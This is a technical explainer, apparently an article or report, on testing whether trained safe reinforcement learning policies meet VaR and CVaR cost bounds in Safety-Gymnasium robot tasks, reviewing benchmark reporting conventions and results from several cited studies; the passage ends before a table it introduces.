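# Measuring whether trained safe RL policies satisfy percentile cost bounds

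## Percentile cost bounds and how safe RL agents are tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings, which are usually simulated, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going well. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

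Safe RL adds a second number to the reward at every step, the cost, which is zero when nothing bad happens and positive when the agent does something its designers want to limit, such as driving through a forbidden area. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed keeping the cost separate from the reward and stating the safety requirement as a limit, instead of subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. They argued that nobody can check before training which weight matches the level of safety they have in mind. If the weight is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

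Write C for the episode cost, the sum of the step costs over one complete episode, and d for the budget. The standard problem is then:

maximise mean return, subject to mean C ≤ d

The sum is undiscounted, so a violation at the last step counts as much as one at the first. Training algorithms often shrink later costs by a factor such as 0.99 per step, so their internal cost estimates are a somewhat different quantity. The mean is taken over everything that varies between episodes: the starting state, chance events in the simulator and any randomness in the policy's choices. Two policies with the same mean cost are equally acceptable under this problem, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it in a few terrible episodes, which a percentile cost bound would limit.

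### The benchmark tasks

Most published tests of safe RL agents use one of two related collections of simulated robot tasks. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym, in 2019. It depended on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the collection as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which calls MuJoCo directly. They kept the original robots and navigation tasks and added new ones, including a family of tasks with speed limits. They also changed the physical parameters of two of the original robots, Point and Car, to stop them from oscillating, so costs measured on the two collections are not strictly comparable.

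PointGoal1 is a typical navigation task. Point is a small robot on a flat surface, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards. It must reach a goal circle, which moves to a new place each time the robot arrives. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come, with a bonus on arrival. Eight circular hazards lie flat on the ground. The robot can cross them without physical resistance, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1. There is also a vase, but hitting it incurs no cost at this level of difficulty. The episode ends after 1,000 steps.

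The simulator draws new random positions for the robot and the objects at every reset. Ray and his co-authors wanted this randomness so that agents could not succeed by memorising one route. It also affects cost, because one draw may leave a clear path to the goal while the next puts several hazards in the way. The same policy can therefore finish one episode at zero cost and another far over budget.

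The velocity tasks use HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs along a straight line. The agent earns more reward by running faster, and every step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page lists the threshold as 3.2096, about half the top speed that PPO, an ordinary RL algorithm with no safety limit, reached after a million training steps. An earlier version of the task used 2.8795, so a reported cost is hard to interpret without the version number. With no obstacles to rearrange, episodes differ much less in their setting than navigation episodes do.

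In both tasks, the cost counts the steps with a violation and ignores how severe each violation is. Touching the edge of a hazard adds as much cost per step as sitting in its centre. A cheetah that runs just above the threshold for a whole episode incurs the maximum cost of 1,000, but would incur none if it ran just below it.

The usual budget is d = 25, or 25 violating steps in an episode of 1,000. Safety Gym's designers let users choose the threshold but set it to 25 in all their own constrained experiments, and Ji and his co-authors kept that value. It is best read as a convention that makes results comparable, and nobody derived it from an analysis of the harm 25 steps in a hazard would do.

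### Two ways to bound the tail

Two statistics from finance describe the expensive end of a cost distribution. Both start from the quantile function q(u), the smallest cost z such that at least a share u of episodes cost z or less. Let α be the share of worst episodes under consideration, for instance 0.1 for the worst tenth. Value at risk (VaR) is the cost at the edge of that tail, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost inside it:

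VaR = q(1 − α)

CVaR = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1

With 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, the second formula gives the average of the ten largest costs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) illustrate this with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR of 100 is four times the budget.

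The VaR of this policy is 0 because exactly 90 percent of episodes have zero cost, which makes 0 the smallest cost that at least 90 percent of episodes do not exceed. If one more zero-cost episode becomes costly, the VaR rises from 0 to 100, while the mean rises only to 11 and the CVaR does not change. Such jumps can occur in tasks where many episodes have the same cost.

VaR ≤ d holds exactly when the exceedance rate, the share of episodes above budget, is at most α. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) calls this a chance constraint and describes it as particularly useful where failure is a well-defined event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, since it limits how often that event happens. The paper also points out a drawback, which is that VaR doesn't measure how large the costs beyond it are. VaR is the same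 whether an over-budget episode costs 26 or 1,000, while CVaR accounts for the difference. The paper calls problems with either kind of limit "percentile risk-constrained". Below, "percentile cost bound" likewise means a limit on either VaR or CVaR.

CVaR ≤ d is the strictest of the three conditions. The quantile function never falls as u rises, so its average over the top α is at least as large as its value at the start of that stretch, which is the VaR. It is also at least as large as its average over the whole range, which is the mean. A policy whose CVaR is within budget therefore has its VaR and its mean within budget too. Neither implication runs backwards, and between VaR and the mean there is no implication in either direction, as some invented policies show (α = 0.1, d = 25):

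| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean | VaR | CVaR | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | mean and VaR |
| 80 at 0, 20 at 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 | mean only |
| 95 at 0, 5 at 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 500 | VaR only |
| 90 at 10, 9 at 20, 1 at 60 | 11.4 | 10 | 24 | all three |

The last row shows that a policy can meet even the CVaR limit while individual episodes go over budget. One episode in that row has a cost of 60, but the other nine in the worst tenth have costs low enough to keep the average of all ten within the limit. Keeping every episode under 25 requires a different kind of guarantee.

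Papers often write CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This agrees with the integral above for a continuous distribution, but it can be wrong for these benchmarks, where episode costs are whole numbers and many episodes often cost exactly zero. In the 90-and-10 example, the VaR is zero and every episode costs at least zero, so the conditional expectation is 10, the plain mean. The integral gives the intended answer of 100. Code that averages the costs at or above the 90th percentile can produce the same error.

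The symbol α is even more confusing, because the literature uses it for two complementary quantities. Tetteh and Fleming write α = 0.1 for the worst 10 percent. Chow and his co-authors define α as a confidence level, as does *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), so the same tail is α = 0.9. Some papers mix the two. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) defines CVaR over the worst α of outcomes, then gives a weighting formula that averages the worst 1 − α. Misreading α can change whether a policy appears to meet its budget. At α = 0.1, the 90-and-10 policy has a CVaR of 100 under the first convention. Under the second, which averages the worst 90 episodes, its CVaR is about 11, well within budget. From here on, α is always the share of worst episodes, and figures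 from papers that use the other convention have been converted.

### What "CVaR-trained" means

Many algorithms for the mean-cost problem adjust a penalty weight during training. The agent maximises its estimated return minus the weight times its estimated cost. The weight rises while the estimated cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. Training on a CVaR limit means replacing the estimate of mean cost with an estimate of CVaR, which requires the agent to learn something about the whole distribution of future costs.

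Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, did this by training one network to predict the mean of the future cost and another to predict its variance. They assumed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, for which CVaR has a simple formula. At α = 0.1, it is the mean plus about 1.755 standard deviations. Other agents avoid this assumption by learning a set of quantiles. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the Gaussian assumption can fail for distributions with heavy tails or several peaks. The 90-and-10 policy's cost distribution has two peaks, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the Gaussian formula puts its CVaR at about 63, while the true value is 100.

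"CVaR-trained" thus describes the quantity that the algorithm was designed to limit during training, but it isn't evidence that the finished policy meets the limit. The algorithm's estimate may be wrong, and it usually covers discounted future cost from a given state and action, whereas the bound applies to the undiscounted cost of complete episodes. Researchers can test the bound directly only by running evaluation episodes after training, with learning switched off.

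### A claim about a policy or a claim about an algorithm

Suppose those episodes give a CVaR of 20. This is evidence about one policy from one training run. The random seed determines the initial network weights and the randomness in the agent's experience, so the same algorithm with another seed produces another policy, which can be very different. Showing that one policy meets the bound therefore doesn't show that the algorithm reliably produces policies that meet it.

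*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman et al., 2019) builds this separation into its metrics. One of them applies CVaR to repeated episodes of a single fixed policy. Another applies it to the final performance of many training runs, to measure how the worst runs turn out. Both use the lower tail, because low performance is bad. The two metrics can give very different results. For example, one algorithm might produce policies that all have the same moderately risky tail, while another produces mostly excellent policies and occasionally a dangerous one.

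A result from Tetteh and Fleming partly fits the second pattern. They trained one of their agents five times on Walker2d, a velocity task with a walking robot, and measured the CVaR of each finished policy at α = 0.1. The five values averaged 10.7, far below the budget of 25, but one of them was 28.3. They count a method as safe only if every seed passes, so they did not count this one as safe. An engineer about to deploy one of the other four policies could reasonably consider that policy safe if the evidence for it is good enough by itself, since the failed run does not affect how that policy behaves.

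The two questions also require different data. More evaluation episodes of the same policy can make the estimate of its cost tail as precise as needed, but they don't show how a policy trained with another seed would behave. Only more training runs can show that, and they take far more compute. Most of Tetteh and Fleming's own results are based on three training runs.

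## What mean cost shows about the worst episodes

### What the benchmarks report

Benchmark tables for safe RL usually report safety only as the mean episode cost for each agent and task. The practice goes back to Safety Gym, for which Ray and colleagues recommended three metrics: average return, average episode cost, and cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of time steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was exactly on budget. They ranked every agent that met the limit on average above every agent that didn't. Their paper mentions chance constraints and CVaR as alternatives, but all their experiments used the mean.

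"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defends the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, on the grounds that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". It also acknowledges that a training run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the unstable one is clearly worse. The mean cost of a finished policy has the same weakness, because a policy whose cost varies widely between episodes can have the same mean as a steady one.

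For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues ran ten evaluation iterations across several seeds, with a budget of 25. Their tables give each algorithm's mean return and mean cost on each task, without standard deviations. Results with a mean cost over budget are grey, those within budget are black, and the best return among the compliant algorithms is green. A bar chart sorts costs into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe, but it combines dozens of tasks, so it doesn't show the tail of any one policy's cost distribution.

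OmniSafe is a library of safe RL algorithms, and its *On-Policy Algorithms* page gives benchmark results as means with standard deviations. In a comparison of ordinary RL algorithms, its developers explain that these figures come from ten evaluation iterations across several seeds, and their example script trains with five seeds. For the table of safe RL algorithms, they don't say how many evaluations they ran or whether the standard deviation measures the spread between episodes or between training runs.

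Other benchmarks follow the same convention. The *Benchmarks* page of FSRL, another algorithm library, shows the average reward and cost curves of three seeds. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of operations research tasks, bases every metric on the average evaluation reward and cost. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained ten seeds per algorithm and averaged each final policy's cost over 128 episodes. They call a policy safe if that average is below 25, and they chose to limit expected cost because this is the most widely adopted constraint in the field. The "Safe%" column in their summary table gives the percentage of tasks on which an algorithm was safe by this definition, though it could easily be misread as the percentage of safe episodes. The "violation frequency" in *CSPO* (2026) can also mislead, since it is the share of training epochs whose average cost was over the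 limit.

Some papers report more than mean cost. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 evaluation episodes for each of ten seeds, and reports the share of episodes with no violation and the largest single violation. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes a test of PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with an adjustable penalty weight on cost) on a separate task collection, Bullet-Safety-Gym. Over six training runs with 200 evaluation episodes each, the mean cost was 36.1. Cost was above budget in 20.8 percent of episodes, and more than four times the budget in 13.2 percent. The mean alone doesn't show that almost four in five episodes were within budget, or that most of the episodes over budget exceeded it more than fourfold.

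### What follows from a mean

Suppose 100 episodes have a mean cost of 25, for a total of 2,500. Since no cost is negative, the ten worst episodes can average at most 250, which happens when the other 90 have zero cost. If every episode has the same cost, the ten worst average 25, the lowest value possible. Their average is the CVaR at α = 0.1, so a mean of 25 is compatible with any CVaR from 25 to 250.

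In general, let B be the average cost of the episodes outside the worst fraction α. The overall mean is a weighted average:

mean = α × CVaR + (1 − α) × B

B cannot be below zero or above CVaR, which gives:

mean ≤ CVaR ≤ mean / α

Without further information about the costs, neither limit can be improved. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves the upper limit as part of an argument for training on CVaR. The paper notes that the worst case is a policy with zero cost in a share 1 − α of episodes and a cost of mean/α in the rest. Its corollary also allows for error in the cost distribution that an agent learns during training, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the learned quantiles. If the agent's estimate of CVaR is within the budget d, the true CVaR is at most d + δ/√α. If only its estimate of the mean is within budget, the true CVaR can be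 as high as (d + δ)/α. With no error, a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, the bound on the true CVaR is 25 in the first case and 250 in the second.

For that budget and tail fraction, a policy fails the CVaR limit if its mean cost is above 25 and passes if its mean is 2.5 or less. With a mean between those values, it could pass or fail. A mean of 2.5 or less also guarantees that VaR is within budget, since VaR is never above CVaR. A higher mean is a poor guide to the exceedance rate. For example, if 96 episodes have a cost of 26 and four have a cost of 1, the mean is exactly 25, but 96 percent of episodes are over budget.

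Ji and colleagues report 48 mean costs, one for each of eight safe RL algorithms on each of six single-agent velocity tasks. Five of the means are 2.5 or less, and four are above 25. The other 39 fall between these values, so they don't show whether the policy meets the CVaR limit, even if the printed means are exact. On PointGoal1, four of the eight algorithms have means above 25, and the other four are between 18 and 25.

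A standard deviation can narrow the range considerably if it measures the spread between episodes. For any distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, CVaR is at most m + s√((1 − α)/α), which is m + 3s at α = 0.1. The policy with 90 zero-cost episodes and ten that cost 100 reaches this limit exactly, since 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. A policy with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1 has a CVaR of at most 19, so it passes, which the mean alone couldn't show. OmniSafe's table has similar entries, such as 16.20 ± 0.66 for the PPOSimmerPID algorithm on the Ant velocity task. But this entry doesn't show that the policy passes if 0.66 is only the spread between the averages of different training runs.

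The mean cost can be low even when some costs are very high, as in the same algorithm's result on PointGoal2, 12.36 ± 43.39. The standard deviation of n nonnegative numbers with mean m is at most m√n, which it reaches when all but one of them are zero. If 43.39 is an ordinary standard deviation, it must come from at least 13 numbers, too many to be the averages of five training runs. The spread almost certainly includes differences between episodes. At least one recorded cost must also have been above 150, six times the budget, although the mean was only half the budget.

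### Measuring the mean and the tail on the same episodes

Tetteh and Fleming directly tested how far the tail of the cost distribution can be from the mean, using five standard algorithms designed to limit mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each add an adjustable penalty weight to a different ordinary RL algorithm. CPO and FOCOPS restrict each policy update to try to keep the mean cost within the limit.

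The tests used three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. PointGoal2 adds more hazards to PointGoal1, as well as vases that the robot must also avoid. In PointButton1, the robot must press a highlighted button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. Tetteh and Fleming trained each policy for a million steps, then ran the final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time and no randomness in its choice of action. They calculated the mean cost and the CVaR at α = 0.1 for each training run, then averaged these figures over the runs.

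The last column of the table below shows the worst tenth's share of all cost. This share is α × CVaR divided by the mean, which follows from the weighted average above.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR / budget | Share of cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 24% |
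| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 42% |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 89% |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 45% |

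No combination of algorithm and task meets the CVaR limit. Across combinations, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The highest multiple comes from a single training run, so it is weaker evidence than most of the others.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the only row with a mean cost within budget. Its mean is 19, so a conventional table would mark it as compliant, but its CVaR is 139, which means the worst tenth of episodes averaged more than five times the budget. The other episodes averaged only about 6, so these policies incurred little cost in most layouts.

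The other agents, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, all earned returns above 25 on PointGoal1, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, about twice the budget. Even without the worst tenth, their episodes cost 40 or more on average. The mean is enough to show that these agents exceeded the budget, though CVaR is still useful for measuring how bad their worst episodes were.

A second set of tests by Tetteh and Fleming gives a more extreme example. They compared their own agent, OQ-SAC, which is trained with a CVaR penalty, with two other methods on four navigation and four velocity tasks. On PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 over three training runs, a ratio of 10.2.

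At α = 0.1, the ratio of CVaR to mean cost cannot exceed 10, because the worst tenth of episodes cannot have more than all of the cost. The 10.2 must come from rounding, since it is 204 divided by 20, and a mean printed as 20 could be as high as 20.5. A CVaR of about 204 requires a mean of at least 20.35, so the unrounded mean must be between 20.35 and 20.5. The worst tenth of episodes therefore had at least 99 percent of the cost, and the remaining episodes had an average cost below 0.2. The VaR, averaged over the three runs, was at most 15. This agent would have met limits on both mean cost and average VaR, even though its worst episodes had an average cost of about eight times the budget.

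A cost of 204 means that roughly a fifth of the episode was spent in violation. Cumulative cost plots in the same study show that the navigation episodes with the highest costs accumulate them over long stretches. A robot would produce this pattern by stopping inside a hazard or repeatedly circling through one, but not by briefly clipping one.

### How often the mean was misleading

The second set of tests has 24 combinations of method and task. In 14 of them the mean cost is above 25, which rules out a CVaR within budget. In five it is below 2.5, which guarantees that the average CVaR over the runs is within budget. In the other five, the mean cost is between these values and doesn't determine whether the CVaR is within budget. Three of these have an average CVaR within budget: SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on Ant, and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The other two, OQ-SAC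 and SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, are well over it. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76 on PointPush1.

The guarantee covers only the average over runs. OQ-SAC's mean cost on Walker2d was 2.4, but one of its five runs exceeded the CVaR limit.

Across both sets of tests, three combinations have a mean within budget and a CVaR above it. They show that an agent can be safe on average and unsafe in the tail, but all three have very low returns. CPO earned 2.9 on PointGoal1, compared with more than 25 for the best agents, and the two agents on PointPush1 earned about zero. A separate single-seed test on PointGoal1 with only one hazard probably provides an example from an agent that also did its task well. That agent had a return of 27.9 and a CVaR of 40.9. The study doesn't give its mean cost, but the mean could exceed 25 only if the 90 percent of episodes within budget had an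 average cost above 23.

Training length may largely explain why such cases are scarce. OmniSafe's results come from ten million training steps, ten times as many as in Tetteh and Fleming's newer study. The mean cost for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah is 3.44 in OmniSafe's results and 548 in Tetteh and Fleming's. For TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the figures are 22.98 and 47. The two setups may differ in other ways, but many of Tetteh and Fleming's agents had clearly not learned to meet the limit they were trained on.

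It would be more informative to measure the tails of agents with good returns and mean costs just under 25, which are common in benchmark tables. In that range, the mean doesn't determine whether an agent satisfies a percentile bound. The navigation results give some reason to expect large tails, since even the best agents on PointGoal1 had a CVaR more than twice their mean. If that ratio held at a mean of 20, the CVaR would be above 40. The ratio might not hold, because an agent may lower its mean cost mainly by avoiding its worst episodes.

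Tetteh and Fleming also tried to control the tail indirectly, by training standard algorithms with a lower limit on mean cost and then testing them against a CVaR budget of 25. With a training limit of 10, SAC-Lagrangian reached a CVaR of 0 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian reached 0 with a training limit of 5. No limit they tried worked for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah. Each result comes from one training seed, so the experiments show that a stricter mean limit can produce an acceptable tail, but not how reliably it does so. All the training limits were above 2.5, the level at which the inequality would have guaranteed that the policy met the CVaR budget.

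### The case for reporting the mean

Mean cost is the right statistic for checking whether standard safe RL algorithms solve the problem they were given, because they are designed to limit it. An algorithm that keeps the mean at 24 has done what its designers asked, whatever its CVaR is. But when a benchmark labels a policy "safe", a reader may take the label as a claim about individual episodes, which the mean doesn't support. The reason for reporting mean cost also doesn't apply to agents trained on CVaR, yet some papers, including that of Keswani and colleagues, report only mean cost for those as well.

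The mean is also the right statistic if harm adds up. Suppose each violating step causes the same small amount of wear. Over 100 episodes, a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode causes as much wear as one with a cost of 250 in ten episodes and zero in the rest. But equal total costs don't imply equal harm if harm depends on a threshold. If a machine can tolerate 25 steps of overheating per episode and breaks down after that, the first policy never breaks it, while the second breaks it in one episode out of ten. It is unclear which case applies to the simulated tasks, because nobody has tied their costs to a particular kind of damage.

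The practical argument for reporting the mean is that it needs fewer episodes. It uses every episode, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 uses only the tenth with the highest costs, so the CVaR estimate is usually noisier. But evaluation takes few steps compared with training. One hundred episodes of 1,000 steps amount to 100,000 steps, a tenth of a million-step training run and one percent of a ten-million-step run. Some benchmarks already collect enough data for a rough estimate of CVaR. Tomilin and colleagues run 128 episodes for each policy, so about 13 fall in the worst tenth, and averaging their costs would need no further simulation.

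The saving also disappears when most of the cost is in a few episodes, which is when the tail matters most. The earlier policy, which incurs a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and none in the others, has a true mean cost of 10. In ten evaluation episodes, there is a 35 percent chance of seeing no costly episode, which would give a measured mean of zero. A small sample gives a reliable mean only if costs don't vary much between episodes, and a researcher cannot know that without looking at the individual costs.

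## Which episodes and which tail statistic to test

A measured cost tail depends on the test as well as the policy. Researchers have to decide how the agent picks its actions, which layouts it faces, when an episode ends and which saved version of the policy to run. They also have to choose between VaR and CVaR and set α. Any one of these choices can change the result from a pass to a fail.

### Why the agent's own estimate is not a test

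A CVaR-trained agent already estimates its cost tail with its cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current state and action. Tetteh and Fleming warn that the risk quantities in training and evaluation are not interchangeable, so this estimate is not a substitute for running evaluation episodes.

One reason is discounting. With the usual factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 and one 500 steps ahead for less than 0.01. The budget has to shrink too. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, a longer study of their WCSAC agent, convert it by assuming that every step of the episode has the same cost. With discount factor γ and episode length T, this gives:

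discounted budget = d × (1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ) × T)

For d = 25, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the discounted budget is 2.5. Yang and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption of evenly spread cost is not strictly correct, since episodes often have no cost early on. The error can be large. If a robot is safe for 500 steps and then spends 250 steps in a hazard, the episode costs ten times the budget, but its discounted cost from the start is only about 0.6. If the robot instead spends only the first 25 steps in a hazard, the episode is exactly on budget, but its discounted cost is 22, almost nine times the discounted budget.

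Safety-Gymnasium has the same mismatch. Ji and colleagues define its constraint in terms of discounted cost, but their result tables compare undiscounted episode cost with the limit of 25.

WCSAC reduces the problem by checking the limit at states from all parts of past episodes, not just at starting states, so a late violation counts almost in full at the states just before it. But the rule that adjusts the penalty weight averages the CVaR estimates over these states, and this average can be far below the CVaR over all episodes. Suppose that, for the 90-and-10 policy, the layout alone determines whether an episode costs 0 or 100, and the agent can see the layout from the start. A perfect critic will then predict a CVaR of 0 for 90 percent of starting states and 100 for the rest. These predictions average 10, which is the mean cost, while the CVaR over complete episodes is 100. With perfect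 predictions and no discounting, the average over starting states can never exceed the CVaR over all episodes.

The critic's predictions may also be wrong. Yang and his co-authors tested two versions of WCSAC, one with a Gaussian cost critic and one with a critic that learns quantiles. On PointGoal and on CarButton, where a car-like robot has to press buttons, the Gaussian version's penalty weight quickly settled at a small value. Measured costs stayed above the limit of 25, with means of about 37 and 59 for the agents trained at α = 0.5. They infer that the cost estimate had converged to a value below the limit, so the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe and stopped improving its safety.

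The paper's conclusion gives a slightly different explanation, that the weight changed too slowly to keep up with the policy. The first explanation fits the evidence better, because even a slow weight would have kept rising if the estimate had stayed above the limit. The Gaussian shape is probably not the whole cause, because the same thing happened at α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean and the shape of the tail doesn't matter. The budget conversion can't be the whole cause either, since the quantile version brought its mean cost within the limit on both tasks.

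A toy task in the same study shows the effect of the Gaussian assumption more clearly. An agent sends spies on missions and chooses how much risk to take. Riskier missions bring more information but leave more traces. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, a spy retires after five missions if the average reward so far is too low, so some episodes are short and low-cost while others are long and high-cost. The researchers ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian agent met its CVaR limit in the first version and exceeded it in the second, while the quantile agent met it in both. In the second version, the Gaussian agent was safe only for α between about 0.7 and 1.

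Learned quantiles are still not reliable enough to replace a test. Yang and his co-authors note that the loss function for their quantile critic can bias the learned distribution. In Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC agent, the critic was not designed to check the budget. The agent's penalty is based on the worst quarter of predicted quantiles, whereas the test uses the worst tenth of episodes. The penalty weight is also fixed for each task, so the budget of 25 does not appear in the training loss.

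Training logs avoid the critic's errors because they record the costs of real episodes. But those episodes come from a policy that is still changing and, in many algorithms, deliberately exploring. For example, OQ-SAC shifts its actions towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost while collecting data, and the finished policy does not make this shift.

### Actions, layouts and checkpoints

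Many safe RL policies output a probability distribution over actions, usually a mean and a spread for each motor command. The agent samples from this distribution during training. In a test, it can either keep sampling or always take the mean action. Tetteh and Fleming take the mean, although the agent samples each action in their formal problem statement, so they test a slightly different policy from the one in the constraint.

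Whether a policy samples its actions or always takes the mean action could matter a great deal in a velocity task. A cheetah whose mean action keeps it just under the speed threshold has an episode cost of zero, but if sampling noise pushes it over the threshold in 5 percent of steps, its cost is about 50, twice the budget. Noise could also help by freeing a robot that might otherwise get stuck in a hazard. It makes sense to test the policy in the form that will be deployed, or in both forms if that hasn't been decided.

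In one of Tetteh and Fleming's training runs on Ant, the log recorded a return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the final policy, tested with mean actions, had a return of −628. Testing with mean actions may have had little to do with the drop, since the policy also had time to get worse during the rest of training. The final policy passed the tail test, with a CVaR of 6.1, but failed at its task, so reports should always give the return from the same episodes alongside a tail statistic.

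The cost tail reflects differences between layouts only if the layout changes from episode to episode. In StaticEnv, one of the tasks in Yang and colleagues' study, a single hazard and a single goal stay fixed, and only the robot's starting position changes. A policy can pass a CVaR limit there by learning safe routes on one map, so passing is weak evidence that it would cope with a new arrangement of hazards. PointGoal draws a new arrangement for each episode, so the worst tenth of episodes includes the layouts that the policy handles worst.

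Fresh layouts can still be the same for every policy. Tetteh and Fleming reset evaluation episode i with the random seed 1000 + i, so all policies on a given task face the same 100 layouts. This makes comparisons fairer, because no policy can do better just by drawing easier layouts. But if these 100 layouts happen to be unusually hard, every policy's CVaR estimate will probably be too high, and averaging over training runs won't correct it. Running the same seeds again won't help either if the policy and simulator are deterministic, because each episode will repeat exactly.

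The last choice is which version of the policy to test. Programs usually save some of the policies produced during training as checkpoints. Ji and colleagues found that episode costs swing around the limit during training, more so for PPO-Lagrangian than for CPO, so the final checkpoint can be safe or unsafe depending on when training stops. Their algorithm library saves checkpoints so that users can compare models and pick one, which is a reasonable way to get a better policy.

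Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest estimated CVaR biases that estimate downward, however. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true CVaR of 30, and the estimates have independent, roughly Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will typically be around 21, so the chosen checkpoint appears to meet a budget of 25, although none of the 20 does. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another. Tetteh and Fleming avoid it by always testing the final policy.

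### Episode length and early termination

An episode can end early if the robot fails, for example by falling over in Hopper or Walker2d. Tetteh and Fleming add up cost until the episode terminates or reaches its time limit, which follows the definition of episode cost. But a walking robot that always falls within 20 steps can't have a cost above 20, however fast it moves before falling, so it would pass any VaR or CVaR limit of 25. Dividing the cost by the number of steps would remove this advantage, but the result would no longer test the episode budget. It is better to keep the definition and report episode lengths and returns next to the costs.

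The time limit also affects what the budget means. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the CVaR-trained agent ORAC, uses versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps and a budget of 10. Tetteh and Fleming use 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. Dividing each CVaR by its budget may not make the results comparable, even though both budgets allow violations in 2.5 percent of steps.

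Scaling the budget with episode length doesn't make short and long episodes comparable, because costs don't grow in proportion to length. Suppose each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 10 for a 400-step episode and 25 for a 1,000-step episode. A robot that spends 20 steps crossing one hazard and is safe for the rest of the episode has a cost of 20, which is twice the smaller budget but within the larger one. A second robot that gets stuck in a hazard after 100 steps and never leaves has a cost of 300 in the short episode and 900 in the long one, or 30 and 36 times the budget, so no single conversion factor is right for both robots.

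The ORAC experiments also increased the simulated time per step to speed up training. A robot crossing a hazard at the same speed would therefore spend fewer steps inside it and have a lower cost. It would also have fewer chances to correct its course. Results from each setup can show whether a policy met its own limit, but not which of the two policies has the safer tail.

### When VaR and CVaR disagree

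A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the VaR limit with the same budget and α, so the verdicts can differ only when a policy meets the VaR limit but not the CVaR limit. Tetteh and Fleming's hazard-count test contains examples of this. They trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hazards, keeping the training seed, penalty weight and other settings the same, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The last column of the table follows from the exceedance rate, since VaR at α = 0.1 is within budget when no more than 10 percent of episodes exceed the budget.

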